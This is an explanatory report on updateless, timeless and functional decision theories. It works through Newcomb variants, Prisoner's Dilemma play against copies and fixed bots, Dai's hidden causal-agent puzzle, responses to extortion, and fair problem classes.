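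UDT1.1, Dai's 2010 correction, compares all the policies the agent could follow before it considers the input. In this game there are four: always A, always B, A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, and the reverse. The last two are equally good, but this tie no longer matters because both copies run the same code and break it the same way. If they choose A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, each copy then takes the option that policy assigns to its number.

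This works only because the copies share their code and their preferences. Dai saw no comparable fix for agents that differ in both. Reasoning about logical links had failed even for two copies that wanted the same thing, so Dai took the example as a warning that it might not be enough to bring agents that differ to a fair outcome.

### The corrected rule

McAllister states UDT1.1 by replacing the single output Y with a policy f. The mathematical intuition now gives M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if the agent follows f, and

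EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). It does not use X to calculate f*, so the agent could calculate f* once and reuse it.

*Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. There are two possible inputs, "full" and "empty", and two acts, so there are again four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is proportional to money, the policies have these values.

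| If the agent sees the million | If it sees an empty box | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the million is there and take it otherwise. An agent that sees the million looks up "full" in its policy and takes one box, although taking both would certainly give it $1,000 more. The objections to paying Omega apply here too, since the formula contains the assumption that the agent should judge its policy from the prior but no argument for it.

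Comparing every policy also takes a lot of computation. With two possible acts, there are 1,024 policies for ten possible inputs and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Dai described his original algorithm as a brute-force search only to keep it simple, and expected a practical version to find good outputs more cleverly.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

When Dai wrote his post, Yudkowsky was already working on a similar idea, timeless decision theory (TDT). His summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), proposes that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, including in every other instance and simulation of that computation.

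Yudkowsky's argument for bringing in abstract computations starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. An observer knows the exact initial state of each machine but has not done the multiplication. By the standard rules for causal graphs, which represent causes as arrows between variables, nothing the observer learns about one machine should tell them anything about the other. Yet if they hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, they will conclude that the one on Venus does too. He therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result of the computation, with an arrow to each machine.

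A TDT agent treats its own decision as a node of this kind. It sets the node to each possible action in turn and recalculates everything that depends on it, including what its copies do and what predictors predicted. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) argues that this leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and, under certain circumstances, to mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But a TDT agent updates on its observations before it calculates, so, as LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* explains, it considers only the branch in which it finds itself and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

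FDT keeps the graph and drops the update. Its published formula picks the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and x the observation. The "do" sets the node for the decision procedure's output and recalculates whatever depends on it. The observation determines which node the agent sets, but the agent does not use it to revise P. LessWrong describes FDT as neutral about updating, which fits its aim of covering both older theories, though not the formula itself. The formula ranks actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks policies, and that the two versions come apart only in certain problems with several agents.

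Functional decision theory (FDT) uses a graph because some correlations are misleading. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent that treats smoking as evidence of the lesion will give up a harmless pleasure, although some versions of evidential decision theory avoid this. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on the output of its decision procedure. UDT can give the same answer if the line of the world program that produces the cancer depends on the lesion and not on the output of S.

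According to LessWrong, Dai wanted UDT to stay closer to evidential decision theory than FDT does, and so declined to co-author the FDT paper. Neither approach is complete. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never say how to compute the probabilities their formula uses.

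*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates two questions about decision theories: what an agent supposes when it considers an option, and how its choices before and after receiving information should be related. Decision theories also differ in whether they rank actions or policies.

| Theory | What it ranks | Does it update first? | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Actions | Yes | That the agent's computation has a given output, set as a node in a causal graph |
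| UDT1 | Outputs for the input received | No | That S returns a given output, with probabilities from the mathematical intuition |
| UDT1.1 | Policies | No | That S follows a given policy, with probabilities from the mathematical intuition |
| FDT | Actions in the published formula, policies in the preferred version | Not in the published formula | That the decision procedure has a given output, set as a node in a graph of causal and logical dependence |

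### Playing against an exact copy

All of these theories recommend cooperating with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With UDT, the reason is visible in the world program:

```
def P():
    agent_move = S("play")
    copy_move = S("play")
    return PAYOFF[agent_move, copy_move]
```

PAYOFF holds the agent's own payoffs from the usual matrix. There is one input, so there are only two policies. If S returns "cooperate", both calls return it and the program ends with a payoff of 2. If S returns "defect", the program ends with a payoff of 1. UDT therefore cooperates. No policy leads to the 3 for defecting alone or the 0 for cooperating alone, because two calls to the same deterministic code with the same input cannot return different moves.

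According to *Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent playing against her psychological twin cooperates for a similar reason. She treats her reasoning and her twin's as a single course of reasoning and asks which conclusion would be better for her.

A causal theorist could object that writing the world program with two calls to S assumes the answer. Suppose the line for the copy called S1 instead, a program with the same text as S that keeps its actual output when the agent imagines S returning something else. Defecting would then be better by exactly 1, whatever S1 returned. UDT's mathematical intuition should rule out different outputs from S and S1, because they carry out the same computation. But causal theorists and their opponents already disagree about whether an agent should hold the copy's move fixed, and rewriting the game as a program makes that disagreement precise without settling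 it.

As with Lewis's prisoners, the link between the two players need not be perfect. If the other program returns the same move as S with probability 0.9, whichever move that is, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2. Against a program that cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what S returns, cooperating is still worth 1.8, but defecting is worth 2.8.

Choosing a policy in advance is not enough to produce cooperation. A comment on Dai's 2009 post describes two people who each design an AI, knowing that the two AIs will play the Prisoner's Dilemma once without seeing each other's source code. Under a rule that closely resembles UDT1.1, an AI does whatever its creator would have entered for the present input in a complete table of inputs and outputs. An AI following this rule would pay Omega, but if its creator would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the table entry is "defect"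 and the AI defects. Exact copies do cooperate under UDT, because a single policy determines both moves.

### Where the opponent's payoff comes in

Each cell of the game's matrix contains the agent's payoff and the copy's, but the world program above uses only the agent's. Raising the copy's stipulated payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 300 would therefore not change either policy's value.

The choice may not depend on the copy's payoff, even when that payoff differs from the agent's. Suppose the program calls S("row") for one player and S("column") for the other, and the utility function counts only the row player's payoff. There are now four policies, and the best is to defect as row and cooperate as column, which is worth 3. The column copy runs the same code with the same utility function, so it cooperates and gets a stipulated payoff of 0. If the utility function counted the sum of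 both payoffs instead, the best policy would be to cooperate in both positions, for a total of 4. If each copy's utility function counted only that copy's own payoff, the two functions would differ, and the players would no longer be exact copies in the sense UDT1.1 requires.

In the general formula, U ranks histories by the agent's own preferences, and M gives their probabilities under each policy. The opponent is part of the world program, where it may maximise something, follow a fixed rule or copy the agent. UDT does not require the opponent's move to be a best response.

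The opponent's stipulated payoff can still matter as evidence when the agent does not know the opponent's code. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability w to a world program in which the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, and 1 − w to one in which the opponent always defects. Cooperating is worth 2w. Defecting is worth 1, because both kinds of opponent would then defect. The agent should cooperate if w is greater than 1/2. If it learns that the game offers the opponent a large reward for defecting, and believes people who submit programs usually respond to such rewards, it may have reason to judge the policies with a lower w. The size of the reward has no other effect on the calculation.

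## Opponents that ignore their own payoff

A UDT agent uses the opponent's payoff only as evidence of how the opponent will move. Some opponents do not respond to their payoffs. CooperateBot cooperates whatever its payoffs are, and Newcomb's problem assigns no payoff to the predictor that fills the boxes. Game theory usually considers together whether an opponent's move depends on its own stipulated payoff and whether the move depends on the agent's policy, but an agent facing such opponents has to consider the two questions separately.

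An opponent is payoff-indifferent if its move does not depend on its own stipulated payoff, and policy-sensitive if its move depends on what it predicts or proves about the agent's policy. An opponent can have either property without the other.

| | Its move does not depend on the agent's policy | Its move depends on the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Its move does not depend on its own payoff** | CooperateBot, DefectBot, or a player that tosses a coin | A mirror, which makes whatever move it predicts the agent will make |
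| **Its move depends on its own payoff** | A maximiser that cannot predict the agent | A maximiser that predicts the agent and adjusts its move |

FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate, belongs in the same cell as the mirror.

### The best policy against each

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent needs only two numbers to choose between cooperating and defecting. Let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent's policy is to cooperate, and d the probability that it cooperates if the agent's policy is to defect. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d), or 2d + 1. UDT therefore cooperates if

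c − d > 1/2.

The opponent's payoffs do not appear in this condition. What matters is how much more likely the agent's cooperation makes the opponent's.

Against a fixed opponent c equals d, so UDT defects. It gets 3 instead of 2 against CooperateBot and 1 instead of 0 against DefectBot. Against a player that tosses a fair coin, defecting is worth 2 on average and cooperating is worth 1. UDT has no general preference for cooperation, and its reputation for cooperating comes from how it plays against copies of itself. It would also take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where someone had filled the opaque box without trying to predict the agent, because the contents would not depend on its choice.

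A perfect mirror has c = 1 and d = 0, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and UDT cooperates. If the mirror predicts correctly with probability a, then c = a and d = 1 − a, and UDT cooperates if a is greater than 3/4. Evidential decision theory gives the same threshold for one of Lewis's replicas. The mirror does not maximise its own payoff, because when it predicts cooperation it cooperates and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. A contrary player that does the opposite of what it predicts has c = 0 and d = 1, so UDT defects against it and gets 3.

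The agent might also use a policy that leaves its move to chance. Suppose it cooperates with probability p, and the mirror predicts p and then independently cooperates with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p,

so it should still cooperate every time. But a more lenient mirror might cooperate whenever it predicts that the agent is more likely than not to do so. An agent that cooperates 51% of the time would then get 2 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.49, which is better than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. Neither mirror cares about its own payoff, but the agent should play differently against them because they respond differently to its policy.

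If a maximiser cannot predict what a UDT agent will do, it defects, because defection is its dominant strategy, and the UDT agent defects in return. The agent uses the maximiser's payoffs to predict that it will defect, and then treats it exactly like DefectBot.

A maximiser that can predict the agent's move is not necessarily policy-sensitive. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that best-responds to its prediction defects whatever it predicts, so c and d are both 0 and UDT defects. The prediction matters if we cut the opponent's payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 1 and leave the agent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (2 instead of 1) and to defect against a defector (1 instead of 0). UDT cooperates with this opponent and gets 2, although defection still strictly dominates cooperation for the agent.

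If the opponent has the same new payoffs but cannot predict the agent, it may expect the agent to defect because defection dominates, and so defect itself. UDT then defects too. The two opponents have the same payoffs, but UDT plays differently against them because only one responds to its policy. UDT plays the same way against the perfect mirror and the predicting maximiser, although only the maximiser cares about its payoff. UDT's choice therefore depends on how the opponent responds to the agent's policy, and the opponent's concern for its own payoff matters only as evidence about that response.

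### Whether such players exist

A game theorist might object that the top row of the table should be empty, because a player that cooperates when the matrix gives it more for defecting must be maximising some other utility. The numbers in the matrix would then be wrong, and the player would be playing a different game.

This objection draws on the theory of revealed preference, which *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (Beckmann 2005) traces to the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson showed in 1938 that if a person's choices are consistent in a certain way, an observer can derive a complete ranking of the options from them. Some economists concluded that a preference is just a pattern of choice. On that view, a player that regularly chooses against its own utility is impossible by definition. The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1998. He argued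 that if the players' utilities are just their dispositions to choose, a player who cooperates is either "playing a different game" or too incoherent to be playing any game. He concluded that the question of what one player would do if the other cooperated has no answer.

That conclusion is a problem even when opponents care about their payoffs. As Beckmann points out, game theorists justify their solutions by reasoning about what would happen if a player made some other move, and equating preference with choice makes such reasoning meaningless. UDT also depends on this reasoning, since the agent has to work out what would follow from policies it will not adopt.

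Choices may also not reveal preferences so directly. Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act against their personal preferences out of social responsibility. Daniel Hausman argued that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. For example, a player might want the payoff of 3 as much as the matrix implies, but cooperate because it wrongly believes that the agent is its exact copy. Its cooperation would then be a poor reason to change the matrix.

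A more moderate version of the objection avoids these criticisms. Beckmann proposes that preferences determine choices instead of being identical to them, and that a game's outcomes should include everything that matters to the players. The textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* does this for a prisoner who cares about his partner's sentence, putting both prisoners' sentences in each cell of the matrix. Someone who saw only the first prisoner's sentence in each cell might mistake him for CooperateBot.

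UDT can accept all this without changing its choice, because it needs a forecast of the opponent's behaviour but does not need to know which utilities, if any, produce that behaviour. Suppose the theorist insists on giving the mirror utilities that its behaviour maximises. The mirror must then prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so its utilities might be 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. These are the payoffs of the predicting maximiser in the modified game. The mirror moves from the top row of the table to the bottom, but c is still 1 and d is still 0, so UDT still cooperates.

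The idea that a player needs only a forecast of the opponent's behaviour to choose a move is older than UDT. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey analysed games using the player's own probabilities, and found that many of game theory's standard distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, then seemed unimportant.

John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that rejecting game theory's solution concepts throws away useful information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He thought these concepts can help to form reasonable expectations of what players will do even when they are not fully rational. Harsanyi is right about how an agent might form its forecast. If it knows only that a stranger wants money and understands the game, the payoffs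 may be its best evidence. But his point does not apply to an agent that has read CooperateBot's code, because that agent already knows more about what CooperateBot will do than it could infer from the payoffs.

Knowing how often an opponent cooperates tells the agent what to do only if the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy. A perfect mirror, for example, cooperates half the time against a population in which half the agents cooperate, yet UDT should cooperate with it. The forecast therefore has to include a probability of cooperation for each policy the agent might adopt. These probabilities can be very hard to find when the opponent is itself trying to forecast the agent, and UDT leaves the task to the mathematical intuition.

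### When others care how the agent treats a rock

Nate Soares has described a mixed population in which UDT cooperates with a fixed opponent, even when it can see exactly what that opponent is. Some of the players are rocks with "cooperate" written on them, which amount to CooperateBots. The rest are discerning players who cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock.

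Let r be the proportion of rocks, and suppose the agent recognises each opponent on meeting it. There are two observations and two moves, so the agent has four policies.

| Against a rock | Against a discerning player | Expected payoff | With 10% rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 + 2r | 1.2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 + r | 1.1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3r | 0.3 |

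An agent that exploits rocks gets 3 from each of them, but the discerning players all defect against it. Its best reply is to defect against them too, which gets it 1 from each. If rocks make up a fraction r of the population, its average payoff is 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2, so UDT cooperates with rocks if they make up less than half the population.

When the agent meets a rock, it knows that defecting would get it 3 instead of 2 and that the rock will not respond. An updating agent that treats the discerning players' moves as settled would defect. UDT cooperates for the same reason that it pays Omega: the policy that is best by its prior requires accepting a small loss after this observation. Anyone who rejects the argument for paying Omega can also reject the argument for cooperating with the rock.

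The example also shows that the agent has to consider more than an opponent's own move before treating it as fixed and defecting against it. The rock makes the same move whatever the agent does, but other players in the world program may respond to how the agent treats rocks, and their responses are also consequences of its policy. The rule that UDT defects against CooperateBot holds if no other player's move depends on that defection.

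The result depends heavily on the population. Suppose the agent stands to gain or lose k times as much in a meeting with a rock as in any other meeting. Sparing rocks then loses rk and gains 1 − r, so with 10% rocks the agent should exploit them once k is greater than 9. Contrary players might also exist, who cooperate only with agents that both cooperate with them and would exploit a rock. If discerning players make up a share s of the population and contrary players a share t, and the agent can recognise them all, it should spare the rocks only if s is greater than r + t. Soares thinks the case is possible but unlikely to matter much. He doubts that many agents would punish others for exploiting rocks, and he advises anyone who does not want to be exploited to stop being a rock.

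### Hidden causal agents

The discerning players can tell who would exploit a rock. But if players cannot see what kind of agent they are facing, others can exploit UDT agents. Dai raised this problem in 2009, in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. It became known as "2TDT-1CDT" because his example has two timeless players and one causal player.

In the original version, Omega has built two AIs that follow timeless decision theory (TDT), one to maximise paperclips and the other staples. Omega asks the agent to design a third AI and shows the design to the first two. It then picks two of the three at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without telling either which AI it is facing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

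If the agent submits a causal player, each TDT player has an even chance of facing the other TDT player or the causal one. A TDT player that cooperates expects 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5. If it defects, so will the other TDT player, and it gets 1. Both TDT players therefore cooperate, and the causal player defects and gets 6. If the agent submits another TDT player instead, all three cooperate and the submitted player gets 5. The agent should therefore submit the causal player, even if it follows TDT itself. This result depends on the exact payoffs. With this report's usual matrix, the TDT players would expect 1 whether they cooperated or defected, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

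Yudkowsky had claimed that TDT is reflectively stable for problems where an agent's payoff depends on the type of decision it makes and not on the exact algorithm behind it. He suggested that Dai's example falls outside this class, because the two TDT players respond to how the third player's decision depends on theirs. He also wondered whether the TDT players might defect unconditionally against anyone who submitted a causal player, to remove the incentive to submit one.

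That second suggestion would not help if nobody had chosen the causal player. For instance, the hidden causal agents in the large population that Dai described in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* could result from random mutations. Suppose that 80% of that population follow UDT and all make the same move because their decisions are linked, while the other 20% follow causal decision theory. Random pairs play once with the usual payoffs.

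If the UDT agents cooperate, each gets 2 from four partners in five and 0 from the fifth, an average of 1.6. If they defect, everyone defects and they get 1, so they cooperate. A causal agent gets 3 from four partners in five and 1 from the fifth, an average of 2.6. More generally, for any proportion w of UDT agents greater than one half, the UDT agents cooperate and average 2w, while the causal agents average 2w + 1.

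As Dai pointed out, everyone in this population can know exactly how many causal agents there are, so nobody is mistaken about the odds. The UDT agents cooperate because cooperating is worth more to them than defecting, even after allowing for the partners who will exploit them.

### What the puzzle shows

The puzzle weakens a popular argument for theories like UDT. Yudkowsky criticised philosophers for relying on intuitions about what is reasonable, when they could look at which agents "walk away with huge heaps of money" and work out how to do the same. In Dai's population, the causal agents end up richer. A defender of UDT can answer that a UDT agent never had the option of getting 2.6, since if it defected the others would too. But causal theorists make much the same reply about Newcomb's problem, saying that a two-boxer never had the option of getting the million once the being had left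 the box empty.

The puzzle does not show that a UDT agent would do better by defecting or by rewriting itself as a causal agent. Dai thinks that if one UDT agent decided to rewrite itself, the others would reason the same way and do likewise, and their average payoff would fall from 1.6 to 1. A causal agent that became updateless would see its payoff fall from 2.6 to roughly 1.6, so each kind of agent has a reason to stay as it is.

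It is also doubtful that the causal agents owe their advantage to causal decision theory. Another respondent argued that they do better because they belong to a smaller group. Suppose the 20% also follow UDT, but their decisions are linked only to each other's. If a whole group switches from defecting to cooperating, each member gains 1 when meeting another member and loses 1 when meeting an outsider, whatever the outsider does. A group therefore benefits from cooperating only if it makes up more than half the population. The 80% will cooperate and average 1.6, while the 20% will defect and average 2.6, even though everyone follows UDT.

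Dai objected that the situation is not symmetrical, because a UDT minority among causal agents would do no better than the majority. That is true, since everyone in such a population would defect and get 1, but it is compatible with the explanation based on group size. A small group can profit only if the larger group cooperates, and causal agents never cooperate in this game. To anyone outside the UDT majority, the cooperators are fixed opponents, and both theories recommend defecting against fixed opponents.

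This explanation raises the question of when two agents' decisions are linked. One respondent thought that a lone UDT agent with slightly different source code might defect against the rest. Dai hoped that UDT agents' decisions would remain linked despite such differences, because otherwise the claim that UDT agents cooperate with each other would matter little in practice. If they do remain linked, the 20% in the last example could not all follow UDT and still defect, and causal agents would have an advantage that UDT agents could not share. If the respondent is right, any agent with unusual code has the advantage, and UDT agents cooperate with each other much less often than one would expect from their shared theory. Yudkowsky observed that an agent cannot simply decide to be unusual, because others that reason as it does would try the same thing.

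The causal agents' advantage might also be temporary. If more successful agents had more descendants, the causal agents would spread until UDT agents made up only half the population. Beyond that point the UDT agents would do better by defecting, and everyone would get 1. UDT agents who foresaw this and cared about later rounds would have to include those rounds in the world program. One respondent suggested that UDT agents would defect from the start if the causal agents could use their winnings to take over. Yudkowsky considered a similar strategy, in which TDT agents set a minimum level of cooperation and all defect if a noticeable group of defectors pushes the population below it. He was very unsure whether it would work.

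### If the types are visible

The causal agents' advantage disappears if everyone can see what kind of agent they are facing. A UDT agent can then cooperate with other UDT agents and defect against causal ones.

| | Average for a UDT agent | Average for a causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Types hidden, UDT agents cooperate** | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| **Types hidden, UDT agents defect** | 1 | 1 |
| **Types visible, UDT agents cooperate only with each other** | 1.8 | 1 |

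UDT agents now get 2 from four out of five partners and 1 from the fifth. Causal agents get 1 from every partner, so a causal agent would gain about 0.8 by becoming a UDT agent if others could see the change. The ranking of the two theories has reversed, though neither the theories nor the players' payoff tables have changed.

Imperfect information about types may not be enough to produce this reversal. Suppose each player sees a label on its partner that is correct with probability v, and that errors are independent. If UDT agents cooperate only with partners labelled as UDT agents, they average 1 + v with each other and v with causal agents, for an overall average of 0.8 + v. Cooperating with everyone would give them 1.6, so they should act on the labels only if v exceeds 0.8. Below that, they lose more by defecting against mislabelled UDT agents than they save by defecting against causal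 ones.

If labels are 75% accurate, UDT agents still cooperate with everyone, and causal agents still average 2.6. At 90% accuracy, UDT agents discriminate and average 1.7. The causal agents' average then falls to 1.16, because they get 3 from the one UDT partner in ten who mistakes them for UDT agents and 1 from everyone else.

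## Opponents that threaten or punish

The causal agents in Dai's population exploited UDT agents but gained nothing from harming them. An adversarial opponent tries to lower the agent's payoff, or threatens to, even when doing so lowers its own. It may want a payment, gain whatever the agent loses, or punish the agent for following a particular decision theory. A UDT agent can deter many opponents that want payment, but it has no defence against a predictor committed to punishing UDT agents.

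### Threats made for gain

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to do it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob believes her and considers only what happens from now on, he pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $10,000. But Alice gains nothing from pressing the button. She makes the threat because she expects him to pay, and would leave him alone if she could predict that he would refuse. Schwarz lists blackmail among the standard examples of situations in which it would be better to be irrational. Under UDT, refusing can be the rational policy, depending on who is making the threats.

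Suppose that the agent loses 10 if it pays and 100 if a threat is carried out. Most attackers predict the agent's policy and threaten it only if they expect the agent to pay. The rest, a fraction e of all attackers, threaten everyone and punish anyone who refuses, regardless of their own payoff.

| Policy | Loss to attackers that predict | Loss to attackers that threaten regardless | Expected loss |
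|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 100 | 100e |

UDT therefore refuses only if e is below 10%. If e is 5%, UDT loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying. If e is 20%, it would lose 20 on average by refusing, so it pays. People sometimes overstate this by claiming that updateless agents never give in to blackmail. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says more carefully that they "resist simple forms of blackmail".

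Refusing can turn out worse than paying even when it is the best policy. An agent known to refuse can infer from a threat that the attacker is one of those who punish regardless, since the others would not have threatened it. It then expects to lose 100 by refusing and 10 by paying, but under UDT it still refuses. Anyone who thinks an agent should keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging will also think it should pay here.

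If the agent could tell the two kinds of attacker apart, it could pay only those who would threaten it regardless. Its expected loss would then be 10e, lower than under either of the other policies. But this would reward attackers for becoming the kind that threatens regardless.

The attackers' predictions also have to be accurate. Suppose every attacker predicts the agent's policy correctly with probability a and carries out any threat that the agent resists. A refusing agent loses 100(1 − a) on average and a paying agent loses 10a, so refusing is better only if a exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

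Bob could instead leave his answer to chance. If he pays with probability b, Alice expects to gain 1,000b and lose 500(1 − b), so threatening him is worthwhile only if b exceeds 1/3. If she knows b, he can deter her by paying slightly less than a third of the time. He then loses about $7,000 on average to an attacker who threatens regardless, instead of $10,000 if he never pays. This policy is better than always paying if such attackers make up less than a seventh of the total, whereas never paying is better than always paying only if they make up less than a tenth.

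An attacker that cares about its payoff may still have good reason to punish someone it knows will refuse. In *extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an attacker with twenty targets. If one of them resists, carrying out the threat shows the other nineteen that the attacker is serious, so it may even hope for some resistance.

Suppose that this attacker threatens twenty targets. Each payment is worth 10 to it, each punishment costs it 100, and the targets who are willing to pay will do so only if it punishes everyone who refuses. If one target refuses, the attacker collects 190 and spends 100, so the threat is still profitable. If two refuse, it would collect 180 and spend 200, so it would do better to threaten nobody. A single UDT agent among nineteen people who will pay should therefore pay too. But if one other target's decision is linked to the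 agent's, and the attacker can predict them both, the two should refuse.

Armstrong points out that the incentives differ when there are many possible attackers and only one target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The attackers have no other targets to impress, and the government has a reason to discourage future attackers. With many attackers and many targets, he finds the outcome hard to predict because several patterns of behaviour can be stable.

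### Telling a threat from an offer

A rule of refusing threats is useful only if the agent can recognise a threat. Ginsburg and Shechtman observe in *Blackmail* that a key employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless he gets a raise, even when his employer is particularly vulnerable. They complain that legal writers have failed to define blackmail in a way that separates it from such lawful bargaining.

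Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, starts from the rule that threatening to do something unless one gets something in return is ordinarily permissible if the act itself is permissible, and ordinarily impermissible if it is not. He calls the first case bargaining and the second extortion. Blackmail does not fit the rule well, because someone who may lawfully reveal a secret often may not demand money for keeping it. The rule also depends on social and legal norms that do not appear in a game's payoffs.

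Armstrong argues that extortion and trade offers differ little except in their "default point", meaning what would happen if nobody made the demand. Refusing a trade returns both sides to the default, while resisting extortion leaves the target worse off than the default if the attacker carries out the threat. Armstrong contrasts extortion with what he calls brinkmanship, which is threatening to wreck a deal to get better terms. A reputation for carrying out threats helps an extorter with its other targets, but a reputation for wrecking deals drives away other partners.

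The default is hard to identify. Suppose a passer-by will save a drowning child only if the parents pay $1,000. This is an offer if the default is that nobody comes by, but it looks like extortion if the default is that a decent passer-by saves the child for free. When a reader asked about a dominant buyer that deals only with suppliers who cut their prices, Armstrong thought this was closer to extortion, since a small supplier with no other customers would go out of business, although the buyer would be acting legally. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* lists several other attempts at a definition, including Armstrong's "Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail".

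UDT does not need a definition of a threat if the agent knows how the other party responds to its policy. Suppose that an illness will cost the agent 100 unless a doctor treats it for a fee of 10, and that the doctor visits only patients she predicts will pay. Once the doctor arrives, the agent can pay 10 or lose 100, as it could after a threat. But an agent with a policy of refusing the doctor loses 100 to the illness, whereas an agent with a policy of refusing blackmail loses nothing to a blackmailer who can predict its refusal. UDT therefore pays the doctor and refuses the blackmailer.

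This calculation still includes the default, as a prediction of what will happen if the other party stays away. Nesov suspected that people call something blackmail when they have already sensed that they should refuse. On his view, the word describes the result of the calculation and cannot replace it. An agent that cannot predict how others respond to its policy still has no reliable way to tell threats from offers.

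### An opponent that gains what the agent loses

A blackmailer would rather have the money than see the agent suffer. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the players' payoffs add up to zero, so an opponent that maximises its own payoff also minimises the agent's, and the agent cannot change this by choosing a different policy.

In matching pennies, suppose the agent wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent knows the agent's policy, it will beat "always heads" by showing tails and "always tails" by showing heads, so every deterministic policy loses 1. Now let the agent show heads with probability p, and suppose the opponent knows p but not which side the agent will show. If p is above 1/2, the opponent shows tails and the agent's average payoff is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. If p is below 1/2, the opponent shows heads and the average is 2p − 1. Either way, the policy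 is worth

−|2p − 1|,

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 0. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 per round on average.

UDT recommends an even mixture here because the opponent's move depends on the agent's policy. If the opponent's move were fixed, randomising would never help, because the average of two payoffs cannot exceed the larger one.

A policy in UDT1.1 maps observations to actions, so to randomise, the agent needs to observe something random, such as a coin it tosses in private. It can then safely let its opponent know that its policy is "show whatever the coin shows". A program might instead use a pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but follow from a starting value called a seed. An opponent that can read both the code and the seed can calculate the next number and win every round. If the opponent has a probability s of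 seeing the agent's coin, the even mixture is worth −s. If the opponent can see all of the agent's sources of randomness, the agent loses 1 under any policy.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) rejects the idea that rational agents must randomise to minimise regret, which measures how much more they could have got from another option. One objection it raises is that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise its rewards. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, if regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, a one-boxer has $1,000 of regret every time and a two-boxer has none, although the one-boxer gets $999,000 more. UDT avoids this objection because it recommends randomising in matching pennies on the grounds that this increases the agent's expected payoff.

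### Predictors that punish a theory

Suppose that Omega reads each agent's source code and pays $100 to any agent that has never followed UDT. A UDT agent gets nothing, whatever its policy, while a causal agent gets $100. The UDT agent cannot avoid the penalty by rewriting itself, because Omega also penalises having followed UDT in the past. Rewriting would work if Omega penalised only agents that follow UDT when it reads their code, provided that the agent heard about the game in time.

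The same problem can be constructed for any theory T by having Omega pay every agent except those that follow T, so no theory does best in every possible problem. The UDT agent's loss does not show that causal decision theory is better, because a causal agent would lose just as much if Omega punished causal agents instead.

Defenders of UDT exclude such cases by limiting their claims to a class of fair problems. LessWrong's *Fair problem class*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, defines these as problems in which payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. A problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It becomes unfair if it pays the $10 only to agents that chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet, since an agent that chose X to get the money would receive nothing.

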